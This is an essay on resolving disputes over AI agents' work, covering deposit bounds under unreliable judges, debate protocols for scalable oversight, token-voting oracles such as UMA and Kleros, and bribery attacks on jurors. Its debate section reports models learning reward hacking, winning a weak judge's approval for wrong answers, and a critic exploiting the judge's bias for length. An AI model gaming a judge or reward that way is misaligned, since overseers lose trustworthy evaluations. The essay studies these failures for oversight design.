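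Exact terms tend to be cheaper than vague ones when the same kind of deal occurs often. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that a precise rule costs more to write and a vague standard costs more to apply. If a marketplace spends 10,000 dollars on exact terms for labelling reviews, and a million jobs use them, the drafting costs one cent per job. If vague terms led to a dispute in 1 percent of jobs, and each dispute took 30 dollars of a judge's time, they would cost 30 cents per job. The retailer should therefore use exact terms for the labels and the code. For a one-off summary, trying to foresee every way it could mislead might cost more than the summary is worth.

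### The limit that an unreliable judge puts on deposits

If a judge decides whether the provider keeps its deposit, the deposit must be large enough to deter bad work and small enough that an honest provider will risk it. The earlier condition, p × L ≥ w, covered only the first requirement because it assumed the judge never rejects good work.

Let the judge rule bad work a breach with probability p, and good work a breach with probability e. As before, F is the fee, w the cost of the work and L the fee plus the deposit. A provider that does the work earns F − w − e × L on average, and one that shirks earns F − p × L. Honest work pays at least as well as shirking when

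(p − e) × L ≥ w

and an honest provider takes the job only when

F − w − e × L ≥ 0

So L must be at least w / (p − e) and at most (F − w) / e. The table applies these bounds to the retailer's job, treated as a single judgement, with F = 100 and w = 60.

| p | e | L must be at least | L must be at most | Deposits that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 75 | 400 | 0 to 300 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 133 | 0 to 33 |
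| 0.6 | 0.2 | 150 | 200 | 50 to 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 300 | 100 | None |

With the judge in the last row, a deposit large enough to deter shirking would also drive away every honest provider that calculated its expected profit. Even without a deposit, honest work breaks even at best because the fee may be withheld.

Combining the two conditions gives a simple test. A suitable deposit exists only if

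e / p ≤ 1 − w / F

The right-hand side is the provider's profit margin, here 40 percent, so the judge must condemn good work at most 40 percent as often as bad work. A judge who catches only 60 percent of bad work can still be useful if they condemn no more than 24 percent of good work, while one who catches 90 percent is useless if they condemn more than 36 percent of good work.

A higher fee helps in principle. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.4, the retailer would have to pay 180 dollars and ask for a deposit of 120. An honest provider would then have a 60 percent chance of gaining 120 dollars and a 40 percent chance of losing 180, for an average profit of zero. Few firms would do 60 dollars' worth of work on those terms. If the retailer received the forfeited deposit, it would also have a strong reason to dispute good work. When p equals e, the ruling carries no information and no fee is high enough.

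Making the summary a separate job would protect the fee for the labels and code from a bad ruling. But if the summary costs 12 dollars to produce and pays 20, the profit margin is the same, so the last judge in the table is still useless.

### Splitting a judgement into checkable parts

Easier questions should produce fewer wrong rulings. Tomašev and colleagues give a rule, contract-first decomposition, that a client should keep dividing a task until it can verify each piece. The aim is to make the questions so easy that a formal proof or an automated test can answer them.

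For the summary, the retailer could replace "fair" with four tests that a program can run on the labels:

- Every figure in the summary matches the labels.
- The five most common complaints and the five most common compliments all appear.
- They appear in order of frequency.
- Each gets a number of words roughly in proportion to its frequency.

If more reviewers praise the low prices than complain about late deliveries, the draft that doesn't mention prices until the last line fails the third test, and the retailer can reject it without a judge.

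Passing all four tests doesn't guarantee that a summary is fair. If three of the 10,000 reviews report that a charger caught fire, a summary can pass without mentioning this, though most readers would call it badly misleading. The retailer could add a test for safety complaints, but only if it anticipated them. Deciding whether the list of tests is complete therefore requires a judgement about fairness.

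Dividing a task may also never make every piece checkable. Tomašev and colleagues give the design of a compelling logo as an example of a highly subjective task. A client can check the file format, the colours and the resemblance to existing trademarks, but these checks don't establish whether the logo is compelling. For such tasks they recommend repeated feedback from a person who specifies what is wanted. They acknowledge that people disagree about subjective work even with precise rubrics, which is why their scheme keeps its deposits and adjudication panels.

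If each piece needs a judge, dividing the work can make the final ruling worse. Suppose the contract pays only when ten small rulings all favour the provider, and the judge gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. Good work passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so e is about 0.4. Work with one bad piece fails about 97 percent of the time, so p is about 0.97. Because e is slightly more than 40 percent of p, no deposit works for the retailer's job. Paying for each piece separately avoids this problem.

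Payment for pieces can draw an agent's attention away from tasks that the client can't measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this effect in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model in which an agent divides its attention among several tasks and cares only about the total effort. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may contain no bonus.

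Suppose the retailer's provider is willing to spend 10 dollars of computing on the summary for a flat fee, half on checking figures and half on looking for rare but serious complaints. If the retailer adds a bonus for each correct figure, the provider does best by spending all 10 dollars on figures. The retailer then gets a summary with accurate figures, but the provider hasn't looked for serious complaints, such as those about fires.

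A flat fee works well only if the provider will do decent work without a bonus, as Holmström and Milgrom assume in this part of their analysis. An agent whose training makes it conscientious may do so, but a provider that does as little as it can get away with will not. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easily the client can measure them. The retailer could hire one provider for the labels and the code, with strict tests and a deposit, and another for the summary, with a flat fee and the prospect of more work.

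### Debate

Debate is meant to reduce a large judgement to a small one without deciding in advance how to divide it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. They intended it for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In a dispute over the summary, the provider's agent could defend it and the retailer's agent could attack it. Each would challenge the weakest point of the other's case until the outcome depended on one claim that the judge could assess.

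The main theorem in "AI Safety via Debate" concerns a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer the class of questions called P. If someone supplies an answer with evidence to check, the judge can handle the larger class NP. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

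But optimal play in a debate may need unlimited computing power, and real debaters can lose track of the argument. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. Their 2020 account, also available in audio as BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, reports that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called these obfuscated arguments.

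Suppose the provider defends its summary with 1,000 claims about the reviews, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The retailer's agent may be sure the conclusion is wrong, but it has only 1 chance in 1,000 of attacking the false claim. A challenger in a verification game doesn't have this problem, because it has re-run the computation and can see where the two runs differ.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, a protocol that makes debate more like a verification game. The debaters must be able to write out the full reasoning in enough detail that people could check all of it given enough time. An opponent with similar computing power can then point to a faulty step, and the judge answers only a constant number of questions, however long the reasoning is. But writing out reasoning at that length can take a lot of work, and for many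 judgements nobody knows how to do it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short arguments but changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

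In the example, the retailer's agent could rate each of the 1,000 claims 99.9 percent likely, which is consistent with one being false. The provider doesn't know which one is false either, so it can't show that any estimate is wrong, and it loses. But a provider whose 1,000 claims were all true would lose too, because each estimate would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point. An honest prover can therefore win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error.

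Those three, with Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. In Li, Xun and colleagues' *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the second debater can either win immediately by showing that the first debater's argument depends too much on single subclaims, or choose one subclaim to dispute.

Suppose 99 reviews mention delivery, and the provider says that most of them are complaints. If the provider claims 66 complaints but fewer than half of the 99 reviews are complaints, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. A random check then finds a false claim about 26 percent of the time, and ten checks find at least one about 95 percent of the time. If the provider claims exactly 50 complaints, one false claim would overturn the majority, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol rejects such an argument even if it is true.

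Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ. At each level of the debate, the challenger can choose a false subclaim with probability at least 1 / ρ. In a debate with d levels, the challenger therefore needs on the order of ρᵈ attempts, times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the question. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρᵈ is 64, whereas splitting each claim into 99 subclaims at every level would give 970,299 final claims to check. The honest strategy is best for each side whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every question, while the guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can only ask the judge questions.

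Each of these results relies on the answer to the last small question.

| Result | What the debaters need | What it assumes about the judge of the final question |
|---|---|---|
| *AI safety via debate* | Optimal play, even if this takes unlimited computing power | The judge follows a fixed, efficient procedure whose answers count as correct |
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | Full written reasoning | The judge answers correctly about single steps, and long human study of the whole would have reached the right verdict |
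| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A stable argument and similar computing power | The judge has one fixed answer, yes or no, to each question, and that answer is the truth |
| Li and colleagues | An argument with low sensitivity | The same |

On a contested judgement, two honest judges have different fixed answers. One may hold that a summary should report what most customers say, and the other that it should first report anything dangerous. Even if the debate about the three fires is played perfectly, the winner depends on which judge the contract appointed. In a comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation made of human answers. He notes that a systematic bias in people's answers can make that computation go wrong before the debate protocol is applied.

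Random errors by a judge are easier to deal with than systematic ones. Suppose the provider loses if any of ten final rulings goes against it, and the judge wrongly rejects a true claim one time in ten. An honest provider would lose 65 percent of the time. Asking the judge each question several times and taking the majority answer would fix this if the errors were independent. But as *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out, a safe procedure must also withstand systematic errors, which repetition does not remove. *How to Avoid Debate* questions a different assumption, that the two debaters are equally able and one of them is truthful. In a dispute over 100 dollars, one side may well be able to afford a much better advocate.

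### What happens when people and models judge debates

The latest experiments give some support to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve in a comparison group where a single copy argued for one side. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

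The human judges were still wrong 42 percent of the time after a debate, but they might do better elsewhere, because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles of argument drew human judges towards whichever side used them.

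Training can make both sides better at finding such weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from about 72.6 to 74.7 percent. But in early runs the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. They solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. The limit also stopped the critic from making more complicated points, which a dispute about a slanted summary might need.

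All of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. They show that arguments can help a judge find the truth when there is one. In a contested judgement, an argument can bring out relevant facts. The retailer's agent could point to the three reviews about fires, and the judge could confirm in a minute that they exist. The judge would still have to decide whether a fair summary should mention them.

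This may not require a full debate. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. Criticism helped in three of five combinations of models. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

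In those three combinations, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For a deposit, this means p rises and e stays about the same. Elasky and colleagues did not test tasks without checkable answers, but suppose a critic helped as much with the retailer's summary, raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 while e stayed at 0.4. At the retailer's profit margin, no deposit would work until e fell to 0.28. The judge would have to condemn good summaries less often, but a critic that attacks every summary gives the judge more reasons to condemn them.

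## Deciding disputes by vote

A critic can point out the three reviews about fires, but somebody still has to rule on the summary, and neither side has much reason to trust a judge the other picked. Several blockchain projects leave the decision to a group of strangers, who vote in secret. The contract pays those in the majority and takes money from the rest. Voters can decide questions that a verification game can't settle.

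### Paying voters to agree

The idea goes back to a blog post by one of Ethereum's founders. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, wanted an oracle that could report facts such as the price of Ethereum's currency without relying on any one supplier. He started from the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate often manage to coordinate on whatever stands out. If two prisoners go free only by picking the same number from a list, and the list contains 100000 among seven irregular numbers, most will pick 100000. Buterin argued that the truth stands out in the same way. His scheme has three steps:

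1. Each participant submits a hash of their answer combined with their own address, so nobody can see or copy it.
2. In the next block, the participants reveal their answers, and the system checks them against the hashes.
3. The system sorts the answers and rewards everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Many later designs add a deposit. According to *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019), a common approach is to have people stake tokens on an answer and accept the answer with the most stake.

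Suppose jurors vote on whether the retailer's summary is fair. Each deposits 10 dollars. Jurors in the majority get their deposit back plus a 5-dollar fee, and the others lose theirs. The table gives one juror's gain in dollars.

| | Most others vote "fair" | Most others vote "slanted" |
|---|---|---|
| The juror votes "fair" | 5 | −10 |
| The juror votes "slanted" | −10 | 5 |

If all the jurors expect the verdict to be "slanted", each earns the most by voting "slanted", even if they all think the summary is fair. Both verdicts are equilibria, and the payments don't favour the true one.

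Let x be the chance that most others vote "fair". Voting "fair" earns 5x − 10(1 − x) on average, and voting "slanted" earns 5(1 − x) − 10x, so the juror should vote "fair" whenever x is above one half. The juror's own opinion matters only as evidence of how the others will vote.

The truth is an excellent clue to how other jurors will vote when the dispute is about a price that anyone can look up, but a much weaker one when it is about whether the summary is fair. A juror who finds the summary slanted, but expects a 70 percent chance that the majority will call it fair, loses $5.50 on average by voting honestly and gains $0.50 by voting with the expected majority. If providers win 80 percent of disputes, a juror can earn an average of $2 a case by always voting for the provider without reading the summary, and more if other jurors do the same.

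Buterin saw several of these weaknesses. Anyone with more than half the votes can set the answer, and a group with 49 percent could announce a false answer in advance and lead others to vote for it. In theory, a group with 1 percent could do the same by offering a tiny reward for agreement. He thought this absurd in practice, because people don't reason that far ahead and an established point of agreement is hard to displace. He also worried that voters with a financial interest might shift their numbers slightly, staying close enough to the middle to get paid. A jury scoring summaries out of 10 would have this problem around the pass mark.

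### Juries drawn by lot

Kleros, a dispute service that has run on Ethereum since 2018, works something like a court. People who want to serve as jurors lock up a deposit of Kleros's own token in a court that handles a particular kind of dispute. When a case arrives, the contract draws jurors at random, and a larger deposit gives a better chance of being drawn. The jurors look at the evidence from both sides and vote. Those whose votes match the verdict share the fees and part of the other jurors' deposits.

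The loser can appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. The final verdict determines which jurors in the earlier rounds get paid. A juror in the first round therefore has to predict what the last jury would decide, which makes it riskier for three jurors to agree on a lazy or corrupt answer.

Larger juries also reduce the role of luck. The table assumes a fee of 5 dollars per juror and compares two risks. The third column assumes that an attacker owns 20 percent of the staked tokens and that everyone else votes against the attacker. The last two columns assume that jurors vote independently for what they believe.

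| Jurors | Cost in fees | Attacker wins | "Fair" wins if 70% of the pool thinks so | "Fair" wins if 55% of the pool thinks so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 | 10% | 78% | 57% |
| 7 | $35 | 3% | 87% | 61% |
| 15 | $75 | 0.4% | 95% | 65% |

Appeals work well against an attacker with a small share of the tokens, and on questions where most jurors would agree. On a contested judgement, they mostly move the verdict slowly towards the majority opinion in the pool. If 55 percent of potential jurors would call a summary fair, a jury of three still condemns it 43 percent of the time. At the retailer's profit margin, a suitable deposit exists only if the judge condemns good work no more than 40 percent as often as bad work. This jury would exceed that limit even if it caught every bad summary, and a jury of 15 would meet it only by condemning at least 87 percent of bad summaries. Two appeals would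 bring the total fees to 125 dollars, more than the job is worth.

If most of the pool shares a mistake, a larger jury is more likely to make that mistake. An attacker with more than half of the tokens also gains from every appeal.

### Every token holder a judge

UMA, another dispute service, lets anyone who stakes its token vote on every dispute, instead of drawing a jury. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens staked. Its best-known user is Polymarket, where most bets concern events that no program can observe, so somebody has to report the result to the contract.

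Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, describe a process in which someone posts an event's outcome with a deposit, typically 750 dollars, once the event seems to be over. If nobody challenges the outcome, the contract pays out, as in any optimistic settlement. A challenger has to match the deposit. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), a second challenge on Polymarket sends the question to the token holders. They vote over roughly two days, first submitting hidden votes and then revealing them. An outcome needs 65 percent of the vote to win, according to Liu and colleagues.

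UMA takes the winning vote as the correct answer. Unlike a verification game, it has no other standard by which to detect a wrong result or penalise those who voted for it.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack that Andrew Miller devised against votes that decide disputes. P stands for the voter's normal reward, and epsilon for a small amount added to it.

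Suppose the summary is slanted, and the seven jurors about to vote can see this. The provider uses a smart contract to promise $16 to each juror who votes "fair" if "fair" loses, and nothing if it wins.

| | Most others vote "slanted" | Most others vote "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| The juror votes "slanted" | 5 | −10 |
| The juror votes "fair" | −10 + 16 = 6 | 5 |

Voting "fair" now pays better whatever the others do. If all seven jurors follow their interest, "fair" wins, nobody is in the minority and the provider pays nothing. The provider only has to lock up 48 dollars, since at most three of the seven jurors can be in the minority. The jurors don't have to trust the provider or believe that the attack will succeed, because the bribe covers them if it fails. Secret voting doesn't prevent the attack, because the jurors must reveal their votes at the end to get paid, and the provider's contract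 can read them too.

**Larger deposits** raise the amount the briber must be able to show. Paul Sztorc, who designed a similar system called Truthcoin, proposed that voters in the minority should lose more of their deposit the closer the vote is, up to all of it when the vote splits almost evenly. If each juror had 1,000 dollars at stake, the provider would have to lock up more than 3,000 dollars, though it would still get the money back if the bribe worked. But honest jurors also split closely on contested judgements, so penalising the minority most in close votes would drive careful jurors away from the cases where they are needed.

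Later juries can review the decisions of earlier ones, as in Kleros. The provider then has to promise bribes to every jury that might hear the case. At 16 dollars per losing juror, it would need 176 dollars to cover juries of three, seven and 15. Buterin considered an endless series of rounds and found a weakness in this defence. An attacker can corrupt one distant round by actually paying everyone in it. Voters in all the earlier rounds then expect that result and have a reason to vote for it, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

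**Coordinated voting** could let the jurors take the briber's money. If four of the seven vote "slanted" and three vote "fair", the right verdict wins and the provider has to pay the three "fair" voters 16 dollars each. But the plan is fragile. A juror who votes "fair" earns at least 5 dollars whatever happens, while one who votes "slanted" earns 5 at best and loses 10 if any of the other three "slanted" voters switches. None of the four has a reason to take that risk, and a single switch makes the wrong verdict win. According to Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points*, Truthcoin is instead designed to make attackers distrust each other. It keeps votes anonymous and pays honest voters most when they win narrowly. A voter can therefore gain by pretending to join an attack and then voting honestly, so attackers never know how many votes they have.

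**A counter-bribe** from the retailer would not undo the harm done by the provider's bribe. Suppose the retailer offers 16 dollars to jurors who vote "slanted" and lose. Whichever way a juror votes, being in the minority now earns 6 dollars and being in the majority earns 5. Jurors therefore have a reason to guess which side will be less popular and no reason to consider the summary. The retailer, which is the honest side, has also had to put up as much money as the provider.

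**Splitting the token** is the most drastic option. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) proposes that anyone who thinks a verdict is wrong can put down a very large deposit to split the voting system into two versions, one that accepts the verdict and one that rejects it. Each version has its own copy of the token and punishes voters who took the opposite side. People choose which version to use, and if they abandon the false one, its tokens become worthless. With a normal fee of 5 dollars, a juror who voted against the majority and raised the alarm would gain 275 dollars if the verdict was false and lose 300 if it was true, which makes voting for the truth the only equilibrium.

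Splitting a currency into two versions moves the decision from the voters to the public, which works only if the public can tell who is right and cares enough to act. Buterin observed that smart contracts and the kind of autonomous agents he had in mind couldn't judge which version was right, and suggested that they follow the one whose token had the higher market price. Today's agents can read the evidence, but few people would split a currency over a 100-dollar summary. The 100 dollars in escrow also can't be duplicated, and Buterin notes that a system can copy itself this way only if it controls nothing of value that belongs to another system. Both versions might also survive if half of the public found the summary fair.

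Buterin conceded that such votes might work in practice despite the theory, because some people vote honestly even when it doesn't pay. Polymarket's disputes are the largest body of evidence on this.

### What happened on Polymarket

One Polymarket market in March 2025 was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, and about 7 million dollars was traded on it. Someone proposed "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed yet, and Liu and colleagues recount that voters upheld this answer after it was challenged. The two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April.

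Traders accused one large holder of swinging the result by casting about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. Polymarket called the situation unprecedented but gave no refunds. Others doubted there had been an attack and argued that the usual large voters had backed the answer they expected to win, to collect rewards and avoid penalties. In that case, the voters would have settled on the wrong one of two equilibria without anyone needing to be corrupt.

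The second case was about the meaning of the word "suit". A market with $237 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and many news outlets called the outfit a suit. The token holders voted "No". Derek Guy, a menswear writer, thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. The voters had no obviously true answer to agree on.

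In 2026, voters had to decide whether an event counted if it became public only after a market's deadline. Traders on Polymarket had bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins, for about 2.5 million dollars, between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket then stated in a note added to the market that confirmation after the deadline didn't qualify. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6 percent of the voting power supported "No".

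That margin is little evidence of which reading of the rules was better. Once Polymarket had published the note, every voter could predict how the others would vote, and anyone who disagreed could expect to lose. One trader, who claimed to have lost 500,000 dollars, argued that the voters had to ratify the note because they must respect the rules as Polymarket writes them. Although the vote was decentralised, Polymarket largely determined its result by publishing the note. Two traders have sued the company over the market's resolution (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026).

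Such disputes are common. In June 2026, a market with 345 million dollars in volume stalled over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran amounted to a "permanent" end to hostilities. That volume counts every trade, so the amount that depended on the verdict was smaller. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power.

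### Who votes

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of UMA's voters. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) note that most voters are anonymous and that nothing prevents them from ruling on their own bets. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises the newspaper's main findings:

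- At least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money riding on the outcome.
- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.
- More than 1,150 markets had gone into dispute in 2026 by the middle of May, already more than in the whole of 2025.

One voter with a stake in a dispute may not have changed its result, so the second finding doesn't mean that a fifth of verdicts were wrong. But the analysis may have missed some conflicts of interest, because a trader can vote from a wallet with no visible link to the account that placed the bet.

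The penalties for voting against the majority do little to deter voters with a financial interest in the verdict, even if no one bribes them. Suppose a voter has staked 100,000 dollars' worth of tokens and loses 0.1 percent of it, or 100 dollars, for being in the minority. If the voter also holds a bet that pays 10,000 dollars when one side wins, voting for that side is worthwhile even if it raises that side's chance of winning by only a few percentage points.

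### The price of a majority

An attacker can also buy enough tokens to decide the vote. If voters have staked tokens worth S, and a share α of them decides the outcome, the attacker has to control α × S. A vote is safe from this attack if the attacker would lose all of that stake and could gain no more than G from a false verdict, where

α × S ≥ G

If a false verdict is worth 5 million dollars, the total stake must be at least 7.7 million dollars (5 million / 0.65), so that the 65 percent needed to reach UMA's threshold is worth at least as much.

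Liu and colleagues checked this condition for 3,029 Polymarket markets challenged before June 2026. They used the value of all open positions at the time of the challenge as an upper limit on G, and the dollar value of the tokens that UMA's voters had staked at that time as S. In 24 markets (less than 1 percent), the possible gain exceeded the cost of the tokens needed to control the vote. The value of the staked tokens has fallen since 2025, and on some dates it would have been too low to secure any market with $5 million at stake.

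The other 3,005 markets were not necessarily safe, because a successful attacker on UMA can sell its tokens afterwards and loses only as much as their price has dropped. If it buys 5 million dollars' worth and the scandal cuts their price by 20 percent, the attack costs 1 million dollars, well below the cost assumed in the condition. Liu and colleagues add that a fall in the token's price doesn't depend on how much the attacker gained, and doesn't compensate the traders who lost.

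Liu and colleagues propose a system in which a corrupt majority can lose its stake. Voters commit part of their stake to a particular market, and the vote goes ahead only if the total committed is at least G / α. A further condition prevents the same money from counting in full towards several markets at once. The market pays out after the vote, but the stake stays locked for a period such as 48 hours. Until it is released, anyone can pay a deposit to appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can't reverse the payout, but can take the stake of voters who backed a false answer and use it to compensate those who lost money. Liu and colleagues prove that manipulation is unprofitable in this system.

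Simulations based on the historical stakes were also used to estimate how much voters would have to earn to take part. If checking a case cost a voter 20 cents, 1 dollar or 4 dollars on average, a total reward of about 20, 120 or 480 dollars, respectively, was sufficient for 99 percent of the markets that had enough stake. One forfeited 750-dollar deposit would cover any of these rewards. The rewards are low partly because the system often needs only one voter, or a few, with large stakes. Its security comes from the money these voters could lose, so it doesn't provide the independent opinions that people usually expect from a vote.

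The proof assumes that someone always appeals against a false verdict, that the reviewer always recognises the error, and that every question has one correct answer which voters can find from public evidence. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets, citing the disputes over Zelensky's suit and Strategy's sale as examples. When a question has no single correct answer, nobody can say which voters deserve to lose their stake.

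### The case for the voters

UMA has said that nobody disputes about 98 percent of claims. This is better evidence that the claims are correct than a lack of disputes on a rollup, because traders who are about to lose money have a strong reason to object. But many of the claims are about things like sports scores, which any system could settle. Small traders may also find objecting too expensive, since a 750-dollar deposit can exceed their whole bet. Osipovich and Kessler describe a man who had bet 567 dollars on whether Israel and Hezbollah would agree to a ceasefire, and who disagreed with others about whether a truce with Lebanon's government counted.

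Most disputes that reach a vote are also routine. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 of UMA's votes and found that 54 percent ended in the verdict "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. In August 2025, UMA tried to reduce such mistakes by limiting who could propose outcomes for Polymarket to a list of people with a good record. It didn't change who could vote.

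Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how its markets settle. According to Chepkova, leaving verdicts to outsiders also helped the company argue that it was a decentralised system outside the reach of US regulators. In 2024 Polymarket publicly called one of the voters' verdicts wrong, according to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA’s resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, has described the current process as "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming.

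A voter known as Scout, who admitted to ruling on markets in which he had bets, defended the practice more bluntly, telling the Wall Street Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People who have studied a question closely often do have a stake in it, though Scout had an obvious motive for saying so. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, has its own staff settle disputes, which avoids the problem but requires traders to trust the company.

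### Votes on agents' work

A dispute over the retailer's summary would be tiny compared with these, so buying a majority of the votes to win it would make no sense. Even if 1,000 disputes over 100 dollars each were open at once, and one attacker could win them all, the voters would need a total stake of about 154,000 dollars, and UMA has had many times that amount. A bribe that needs only 48 dollars might still make sense for a single job.

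Paying for the jurors' time is a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues' most expensive case allows a voter about 20 minutes. If a proper check of the summary takes an hour and costs 30 dollars per juror, three careful jurors would use up 90 of the 100 dollars in dispute. Jurors paid 5 dollars each would have to guess, or look for some quick sign that the others would also notice, such as the length of the summary or the provider's reputation. They might agree very often without having checked the work.

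Polymarket's voters can also draw on evidence that thousands of traders have found and debated in public, and perhaps on news coverage, but nobody outside the retailer's job has studied the reviews. The retailer may not want to publish them, since they could contain customers' names or reveal plans for a product, and a jury of anonymous token holders can't easily promise confidentiality. Specialised work is even harder to judge by vote, because most jurors can't assess a chemical analysis or a translation from Finnish, and the few who can will lose their deposits if they disagree with the rest. Kleros's specialised courts help only if enough qualified people join them.

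Public scrutiny also protects large markets. The Ukraine verdict became a scandal because many people had lost money and could see that no deal existed. If a corrupt jury approved a slanted summary, perhaps only the retailer would know, and to everyone else it would look like any other client that had lost a dispute. The token's price therefore wouldn't fall, and no one would split the token.

A marketplace could keep the useful parts of these designs for work of this kind. It could draw a small jury from people or companies with a record in the field, bind them to secrecy, and check whether any have dealt with either side. It could also pay them a flat fee and occasionally test them on cases with known answers, so that they wouldn't have to guess each other's votes. But both sides would have to trust the marketplace to choose and test the jurors.

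AI agents could serve as jurors for much less than 30 dollars an hour. But if most of them ran on the same model, each could predict the others' votes by answering the question itself, and would collect its fee for giving the model's usual answer. A jury of 15 would then provide little more information than a single juror.

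## AI models as judges of disputed work

A contract can send a dispute to an AI model that both sides accepted when they signed, instead of putting it to a vote. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The AI judge serves as the contract's oracle. It receives the work and the contract's constraints and returns "pass" or "fail", and the contract then pays or withholds the fee. The constraints can include limits on computing, data the provider may not use and principles it must follow, so the judge may have to rule on how the provider worked as well as what it delivered.

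For high-stakes tasks, the provider also puts up a deposit. If an independent AI overseer finds that the provider acted maliciously or negligently, the contract transfers the deposit to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Whether the provider was negligent is often disputed too.

Tomašev and colleagues address the judge's reliability only in a footnote. They require that the judge be protected against manipulation, come from an independent body, and undergo strict performance assessments, but they don't say what error rate is acceptable.

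### Why use a model at all

The main advantage of using a model as judge is that it can read everything. An open model can read the retailer's 10,000 reviews for about 60 cents of computing. A person paid 30 dollars for an hour might read 300 of them, with only a 9 percent chance of seeing any of the three reviews about fires. A stronger model would cost more, but a simple question can cost almost nothing. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that an AI system built for UMA answers questions about events for about half a cent each.

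A model also rules quickly, so deposits don't stay locked up for long. GenLayer, which builds a blockchain for AI rulings, promises verdicts in seconds. Its page *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age* compares this with courts that take 344 days on average and cost at least 100,000 dollars. The cost figure doesn't account for small-claims courts, though few companies would use one for a dispute over a 100-dollar summary.

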